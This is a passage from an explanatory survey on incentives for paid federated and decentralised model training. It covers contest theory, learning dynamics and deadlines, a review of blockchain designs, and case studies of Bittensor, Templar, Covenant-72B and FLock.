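A worker who enters the ten-worker contest with 9 units of effort gains 91 one time in ten and loses 9 otherwise. Under prospect theory, the gain has a value of 53.0 and the loss a value of −15.6. With the true probabilities, the gamble is worth 0.1 × 53.0 − 0.9 × 15.6 = −8.7. The theory also assumes that people overrate small chances and underrate large ones. By Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, they treat the 10% chance of winning like 19% and the 90% chance of losing like 77%. That raises the value to −2.2, which is still worse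 than staying out.

The table compares this with two other ways of paying the same 100, using the same estimates.

| Reward rule | What the worker faces | Average profit | Value to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prize of 100 | 10% chance of gaining 91, otherwise loses 9 | 1.0 | −2.2 |
| Three prizes of 33.3 | 30% chance of gaining 25.5, otherwise loses 7.8 | 2.2 | −2.6 |
| Share in proportion to effort | Certain gain of 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

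Splitting the prize in three was just enough to attract the cautious worker with savings of 50, but not this one, because most workers still lose money and the smaller prize no longer has the appeal of a long shot. Proportional sharing works because nobody loses money. It also reduces overspending. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy found that people's spending was closer to the equilibrium, and varied less, when they shared the prize in proportion to effort instead of competing for it in a lottery.

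Weaker workers may also give up sooner than theory predicts. In contests with several prizes, effort should rise smoothly with ability. But in the experiments in Müller and Schotter's *Workaholics and Dropouts in Organizations* (2010), people with low ability did little or nothing, and people with high ability worked harder than predicted. Total effort was still close to the prediction, so a requester who checks only the total could miss that the contest has lost its weaker workers and their data.

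### From students to automated workers

Most participants in these experiments are students competing for small sums that the experimenter gave them. The 30 studies took place in five Western countries. Federated learning workers are usually programs that run for many rounds, and their operators pay for the electricity. No experiment in Sheremeta's table tested automated workers, so the 72% figure does not predict their behavior.

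A program can calculate its best effort without tiring or getting excited, so arithmetic errors should matter less. Spending their own money should also make participants more careful, since people who had to earn their tokens in an experiment spent less than those who got them free. But people still decide whether to join, how much hardware to buy and when to quit, and they can make the same misjudgements in those decisions. People who choose to enter contests may also be unusually keen on them. *High Incentives, Sorting on Skills -- Or just a Taste for Competition?*, a field experiment in an algorithm-design contest, found that workers who end up in a setting they prefer may work at least twice as hard.

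### Workers who adjust instead of calculating

Some models replace the perfectly informed worker with one who reacts to past events. *Mobile Devices Strategies in Blockchain-based Federated Learning* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to phones and laptops that don't know one another's costs or data sizes. The requester offers a fixed budget each round, and a smart contract divides it in proportion to the data each device uses. Every device can see the others' past choices on the blockchain.

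In one version, a device either joins with all its data or stays out. It estimates the payoff U from joining, based on the others' past behaviour, and joins with probability

e^(U/μ)/(e^(U/μ) + 1)

where μ measures how randomly it behaves. With μ = 1, a device that expects to gain 1 joins 73% of the time, and one that expects to gain nothing joins half the time. Economists use the same kind of formula to model mistakes in laboratory contests.

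In the other version, a device chooses how much data to use. It assumes that the others will use as much as they did on average in recent rounds, and picks the amount that would earn it the most.

Fan and colleagues prove that both versions have an equilibrium and show in simulations that the devices settle on stable choices. When devices could choose their amount, more than 90% had stopped changing it by round 20. But this test, with ten devices and a budget of 3,000, is easy. At the average cost, the equilibrium formula calls for 2,700 units of data from each device, and no device had more than 1,500, so all of them should use everything they have. The tests with up to 100 devices are harder because the budget can't keep everyone active. The simulations contain no human data, and the prototype consisted of three computers. The model shows that workers could find an equilibrium without knowing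 one another's costs, but not that real device owners behave this way.

Workers who adjust their effort to one another can also fail to reach the equilibrium. Suppose all ten workers in the contest start at 9.1 units each, close to the equilibrium of 9, and each round choose their best response to the others' efforts in the previous round. Their efforts over the next rounds are 8.6, 10.6, 2.3, 24.8 and 0. Each correction would be sensible if only one worker made it, but all ten make it at once and overshoot. If each worker instead moves only a tenth of the way towards its best response, efforts that start at 5 units rise to 6.7, 7.8, 8.4 and 8.7, approaching the equilibrium.

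Evolutionary games assume even less calculation. Workers copy whatever has been earning more, so profitable strategies spread. Suppose workers in a large population are paired at random, a share p of them trains, and training costs 4. Under the rule that pays both workers 10 if their updates agree, training earns 6p − 4(1 − p) on average and free-riding earns 10(1 − p). Training therefore spreads only if more than 70% of workers already do it. Below that, free-riding takes over. If the contract instead awards 20 to the better update, training earns 6 more than free-riding whatever the other worker does, so it spreads from any starting point, even though no worker calculates an equilibrium.

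Workers who copy their most successful rivals can also raise effort too far. Suppose all ten workers in the contest put in 9 units and each makes a profit of 1. If one of them raises its effort to 10 units, its profit falls to 0.99 but the others' profits fall to 0.89, so they copy it. Effort stops rising at 10 units each, where nobody makes a profit.

### Crashes, deadlines and default settings

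Fan and colleagues assume that devices stay connected throughout, but real devices often don't. Cai and colleagues note that federated learning across phones and sensors can involve up to ten billion devices, often with poor hardware and connections. Systems that link institutions usually have fewer than 100 participants, with professional computers.

If 100 workers each have a 5% chance of dropping out of a round, all of them finish in only 0.6% of rounds. A system that waited for everyone would almost always stall, so rounds need a deadline. Fan and colleagues' mechanism pays nothing to devices that exceed a time limit. Cai and colleagues describe a system for drones that closes a round as soon as time runs out or enough updates have arrived.

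Deadlines keep the training going, but they favour fast workers. If a round closes after 70 of 100 updates, the work of the 30 slowest workers is wasted, and the same 30 will probably be too slow next time. A free-rider who immediately returns the old model always meets the deadline, and may take the place of an honest worker with an old laptop.

The contract cannot determine why an update is missing or why a worker returned the model unchanged. If it slashes the deposit whenever an update is missing, an honest worker loses as much from a crash as from a false alarm. The worker from the copying example, with its deposit of 65, then loses money on average if it crashes more than 10.5% of the time. If the contract only withholds the reward, the worker still makes a profit at a crash rate of 15%.

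Ethereum takes small amounts from validators who go offline and reserves slashing for those who sign contradictory messages, which a crash doesn't normally produce. But commit and reveal limits how lenient a contract can be. To keep validators in the minority from staying silent, the penalty for not revealing has to be as large as the penalty for being wrong, and an honest validator whose computer crashes between committing and revealing pays it too.

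Many workers will run the standard software with its default settings and never choose an effort level, so the software's developers determine how hard the contest is. If the default is 15.5 units, all ten workers lose money even though none of them misjudged anything. If it is 5 units, a single worker who changes the setting to 22 wins a third of the time and earns about 10.8 per round, while the others earn 2.5 each.

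Default software also makes workers fail together. Eliaz's fault-tolerant mechanisms can handle up to three faulty participants out of ten, but if all ten install the same faulty release, they may all fail.

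## How far the assumption has been tested in simulations and live networks

Researchers have mostly tested paid federated learning on simulated workers, whose behaviour they chose. Finding out how many real workers calculate their best strategy, misjudge it or keep the default settings requires observing them. The closest evidence on this comes from a few cryptocurrency networks that pay strangers to train models.

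### The state of testing in 2022

For their 2022 review, Witt and colleagues searched 12 databases, found 422 publications and kept the 40 that combined a blockchain with rewards for participants. The table shows how thoroughly those 40 designs had been tested.

| What the researchers did | Number of designs |
|---|---|
| Analysed the incentives mathematically | 12 of 40 |
| Simulated the workers' rewards | 18 of 40 |
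| Ran any experiment | 33 of 40 |
| Built the blockchain part for the experiment | 15 of 33 |
| Gave participants different kinds of data | 11 of 33 |
| Produced a system ready for real use | 0 of 40 |

Only nine designs had both a mathematical analysis and a simulation of rewards. The two papers by Toyoda's group were among the seven without experiments.

The experiments that took place were modest. Nearly all of them involved classifying images from public datasets, most often handwritten digits. The number of data holders ranged from one to 900, and only two of the designs clearly meant for phones and sensors were tested with 100 or more data holders.

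Experiments have since become larger and more realistic. Lin and colleagues' DICE ran with more than 1,000 validators on a private test network. *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* reports that deployments in healthcare, finance and networks of connected devices have matched the accuracy of centralised training. But accuracy is a result of the training method, and a system can reach it with participants who would have taken part honestly without payment. In 2026, Yan and colleagues found that existing deployments either restrict who can join, need a lot of coordination, or make participants run heavy software.

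### What a programmed cheat can show

In the experiments that Witt and colleagues reviewed, the attackers were simulated. In one, the researchers gave 8% of the workers data from only a few classes and gave mislabelled data to another 2%. In others, workers sent random updates, planted backdoors or gave their accomplices perfect reputation scores.

Such experiments measure well how often a check catches a given kind of bad update and how often it rejects honest work. A designer needs both rates to set a deposit, but the experiments don't show whether the deposit would change what participants choose to do.

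Suppose a simulation has 80 honest workers and 20 free-riders. The contract pays 10 for each accepted update, training costs 4, and the check catches 80% of free-riders. Honest workers earn 6 and free-riders earn 2 on average, so the researchers conclude that honesty is more profitable. If they cut the reward to zero, the honest workers lose 4 each but keep training because they are programmed to, and the resulting model is exactly the same.

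The conclusion also covers only the strategies that the researchers thought to program. If a worker could disguise a copied update at a cost of 1 and get it past the check 95% of the time, it would earn 8.5, more than by training. Real workers therefore have a reason to look for such a strategy, even if the simulation doesn't include it.

Simulations in which programs respond to payoffs, such as the devices in Fan and colleagues' work, come closer to testing the assumption. In *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning*, Yi, Niu and Wei (2025) study participants who choose repeatedly between joining the shared training and training alone. They prove that a practical strategy requiring only limited reasoning leads these participants close to a Nash equilibrium in finite time, but the proof assumes that participants follow that strategy.

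In the copying example, a check that catches 30% of copiers deters a rational worker who has put down a deposit of 65, but not one who has put down no deposit. A direct test of the assumption could keep that check, randomly assign real workers to work with or without the deposit, and compare how many copy.

The contest experiments with students were tests of this kind, and participants hardly responded to the number of rivals. In their review, Witt and colleagues recommended that designers include such biases in their analysis and noted that some workers will ignore their energy costs.

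### Bittensor: who holds the stake and who gets paid

Bittensor, whose validators copied one another's scores, is the largest live case. Its token, TAO, had a total market value of about $3.4 billion in March 2026, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). The network had 128 subnets, each devoted to one task, such as generating text or collecting data. A subnet has up to 256 participants, who are either validators or workers (called "miners" in Bittensor).

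*Bittensor Protocol*, by Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun, is the most detailed study of Bittensor's payments. Lui and Sun collected 6.7 million daily records of 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets, from March 2023 to February 2025. Both work for FLock.io, which runs its own network, so they aren't neutral observers, but their data are public.

On Bittensor, a validator's stake determines how much its scores count. The protocol caps a worker's score at the highest value that validators with at least half of the stake gave or exceeded. Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and give a worker 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. Only the first validator, with 40% of the stake, scored the worker above 0.5, so the protocol cuts the 0.9 to 0.5. This stops validators with a minority of the stake from inflating a worker's pay. But a validator with 51% of the stake can cut off any worker's pay by scoring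 it zero.

Lui and Sun found that a majority of the stake was easy to assemble because a few wallets held most of it. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake, and in more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority. Stake was less concentrated in older subnets and in those with more wallets.

These percentages need some care because the totals must include many wallets that had left. Some subnets had more than 10,000 wallets over the two years, far more than can take part at one time. Workers also have less reason than validators to hold stake, because their pay doesn't depend on their own stake. Even so, among validators alone, the top 1% held about 65% of the stake in the average subnet. In daily snapshots, the median share of wallets needed for a majority was only 1% to 2%, or about three to five wallets in a full subnet.

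Lui and Sun then compared each participant's stake and reward with its trust score, which is based on validators' judgements. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise in perfect proportion, and 0 means they have no such relationship.

| | Stake and reward | Stake and trust | Trust and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.45 to 0.65 | about 0.50 |
| Workers | 0.50 to 0.80 | about 0 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

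They conclude that rewards mostly follow stake and only weakly follow quality. For validators, the strong link with stake is expected, since the payment formula multiplies their scores by their stake. For workers, the formula uses only the validators' stake, so the causation could run the other way, with workers building up high stakes by earning a lot and keeping their tokens staked.

The trust score is also a poor measure of quality because it measures a validator's agreement with the others, which copying also achieves. Lui and Sun suggest paying validators more for this kind of agreement to discourage copying, but that might encourage it. They don't measure how common copying was.

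### Changing the rules

Lui and Sun also tested a stake cap, under which the protocol would ignore any stake a wallet holds above the 88th percentile. On the historical data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority to about 20%, or roughly 50 wallets in a full subnet.

The old data show only what people did under the old rules. If the limit were 50 tokens, someone with 1,000 could spread them over 20 wallets and keep all their influence. The small number of places in a subnet would make this harder, but the calculation doesn't account for it. Like a simulation with programmed cheats, the calculation can't show how wallet owners would respond to the new rule.

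Bittensor did change its rules, though not in response to this study. To counter copying, it began delaying the publication of validators' new scores. In February 2025, one day after Lui and Sun's data end, an upgrade changed how the network divides new tokens between subnets. The 64 largest validators used to decide the split, but it now depends on where token holders place their stakes. Lui and Sun expect this change to affect concentration considerably, so their figures may no longer describe the network.

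### Templar: paying strangers to train a language model

Most Bittensor subnets don't train a shared model, but one called Templar does. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes how it trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could join without approval and earn tokens. The researchers work for Templar and connected organisations, and one of them, Jacob Steeves, co-founded Bittensor, so this is the operators' own account.

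Their payment system, Gauntlet, works like this:

1. Each worker receives its own portion of a public dataset, trains on it and uploads an update before the round closes.
2. The validator runs cheap checks on many workers, such as whether the update arrived on time and whether the worker's copy of the model is up to date. Each failure cuts part of the worker's score by a quarter.
3. It picks a few workers at random, five per round in this run, and measures how much each one's update reduces the model's error. It does this once on the worker's assigned data and once on other data.
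4. It ranks the workers by their results on the other data and updates a long-term rating for each of them.
5. It multiplies this rating by a measure of how regularly the worker's update did better on its assigned data, and pays workers according to the result.

The comparison in step 3 defends against copying. An honest update should help most on the data it was trained on. A copied update was trained on someone else's portion, so it has no such advantage on the copier's own portion, and the copier's score drifts towards zero.

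Gauntlet also subtracts the lowest score from each worker's score and squares the result before dividing the tokens. If a worker's score rose in proportion to its computing power, one account with ten graphics cards would count for 10² = 100, while ten accounts with one card each would count for 10 together. This discourages workers from splitting into several accounts, whereas splitting was profitable in the contest with careless judges.

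However, squaring makes the competition much harsher because it corresponds to r = 2 in the contest formula, which doubles the equilibrium effort. Ten equal workers would each spend 18 to win 10 on average, and only two could take part without losing money. Templar combined the 15 best updates in every round, so many more than two must have joined. Either scores rise much more slowly than computing power, or workers accepted losses in the hope that the tokens would gain value. Lidin and colleagues don't report what workers spent or earned, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

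Lidin and colleagues report one sign that workers responded to the payments. The standard software processed about 400,000 tokens, or fragments of text, per worker in each round, but workers could change the software. In the first half of the run, the model improved faster than one trained in the usual way with 15 machines and the standard amount of data. They take this to mean that workers processed more data or tuned their settings to earn more.

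The result matches what the rationality assumption predicts, but the evidence is indirect. The amount of data each participant used could not be measured, and the estimated total ranges from 100 to 200 billion tokens. The two models were also trained with different methods, and there was no unpaid run for comparison. They finished with almost the same scores on three standard tests.

### From Templar to Covenant-72B

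The same team, now called Covenant AI, used Gauntlet for a much larger run, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe.

| | Templar, 2025 | Covenant-72B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.2 billion | 72 billion |
| Training text | about 100 to 200 billion tokens | about 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Updates combined per round | 15 | up to 20, 16.9 on average |
| Hardware per worker | one H100 graphics card was enough | at least eight B200 graphics cards |

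The resulting model roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on almost twice as much text. It scored slightly higher on a broad test of knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%) and lower on a test of everyday reasoning (80.6% against 84.3%). Open participation and token payments therefore produced a usable large model, which a simulation could not have shown.

At least 70 different participants contributed over the run. On average, 24.4 workers were active in each round and the validator used 16.9 of their updates. The system keeps spare workers to replace any who leave, so the gap doesn't measure cheating. The payments were enough to keep the run going, but they attracted fewer workers than the team had planned for, so it had to extend the training schedule.

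In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of suspending token payments to the company's subnets and selling tokens to pressure it. Steeves's first replies didn't address these accusations. He announced that Bittensor would tie subnet ownership to tokens the owner locks up, so investors could see well in advance if the owner was preparing to leave.

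Whether or not the accusations were true, TAO's price fell from $338 to $285 within two hours. A worker who had spent $300 on training for a payment of 1 TAO would have made $38 before the announcement and lost $15 after it. Models of rational workers usually treat the reward as known, but here its value depended on a dispute that no worker could have predicted from the payment rules.

### FLock: a reward rule without a market test

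FLock comes closer to federated learning than Templar because it is designed for participants with their own data. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock*, describe a system in which workers and validators both stake tokens. Validators earn more when their scores are close to the stake-weighted average, which raises the familiar problem of copying. A worker's share of the reward depends on its rank and its stake:

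shareᵢ = gᵢ · tᵢ^α / (g₁ · t₁^α + … + gₙ · tₙ^α)

where gᵢ is a weight that falls with each place in the ranking, tᵢ is the worker's stake and α sets how much stake matters.

Suppose first place has twice the weight of second. Worker A comes first with a stake of 100, and worker B comes second with 400. If α = 1, B earns twice as much as A for a worse model. If α = 0.5, they earn the same. The better model earns more only if α is below 0.5. Stakes give workers something to lose, but also let a rich worker make up for poor training.

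Cheng and colleagues tested the system by adapting a language model with 72 billion parameters to the data of eight government agencies. They report that it cut the success rate of attacks on the model by more than 68%. But they simulated the agencies on a single cluster of 64 graphics cards, using a public dataset in place of each agency's data. The experiment tests whether the training works with very different kinds of data, but not whether the reward rule works, because no agency had money at stake or a reason to cheat.

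### How these networks differ from federated learning

Templar's validator can check that workers trained because it chooses each worker's data from a public collection and can test the update on the same text. In federated learning, the data stays private. A hospital's X-rays, for example, never leave the hospital, so a validator can't compare the update's effect on them with its effect on other images. Gauntlet's main defence against copying would therefore not work in federated learning. Workers on Templar also can't gain by overstating the size of their data, which is one of the easiest lies to tell in federated learning.

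Public data also makes honest workers' updates look alike. Templar's researchers assume every worker draws from the same mixture of text, and they expect no large differences between honest updates. They scale all updates to the same size before combining them. A clinic with the only records of a rare disease would not draw from the same mixture as other workers, so Templar's results don't show whether the system would treat such a clinic fairly.

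The networks also recruit people who differ from typical data owners. Few hospitals or phone owners have eight B200 graphics cards, and the operators who do may be far more used to calculating costs than the average data owner. If these operators behave rationally, that is only weak evidence that a clinic that joins for the sake of its patients would do the same.

In most of the designs described so far, a task requester pays for a model it wants. Bittensor instead pays workers with newly created tokens, so they can earn money even if nobody wants the model, as long as someone will buy the tokens. This gives everyone less reason to make sure the payments buy good training.

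Token payments also make the rationality assumption hard to test. In the formula U = R − C, an outsider can estimate the electricity and hardware costs in C, but R depends on what the worker expects the token to be worth. A worker who keeps training at a loss may have misjudged the competition, or may have judged it correctly and expect the token's price to rise. One who leaves a profitable subnet may expect the price to fall. An observer who doesn't know what workers expect can explain almost any decision to stay or leave as rational.
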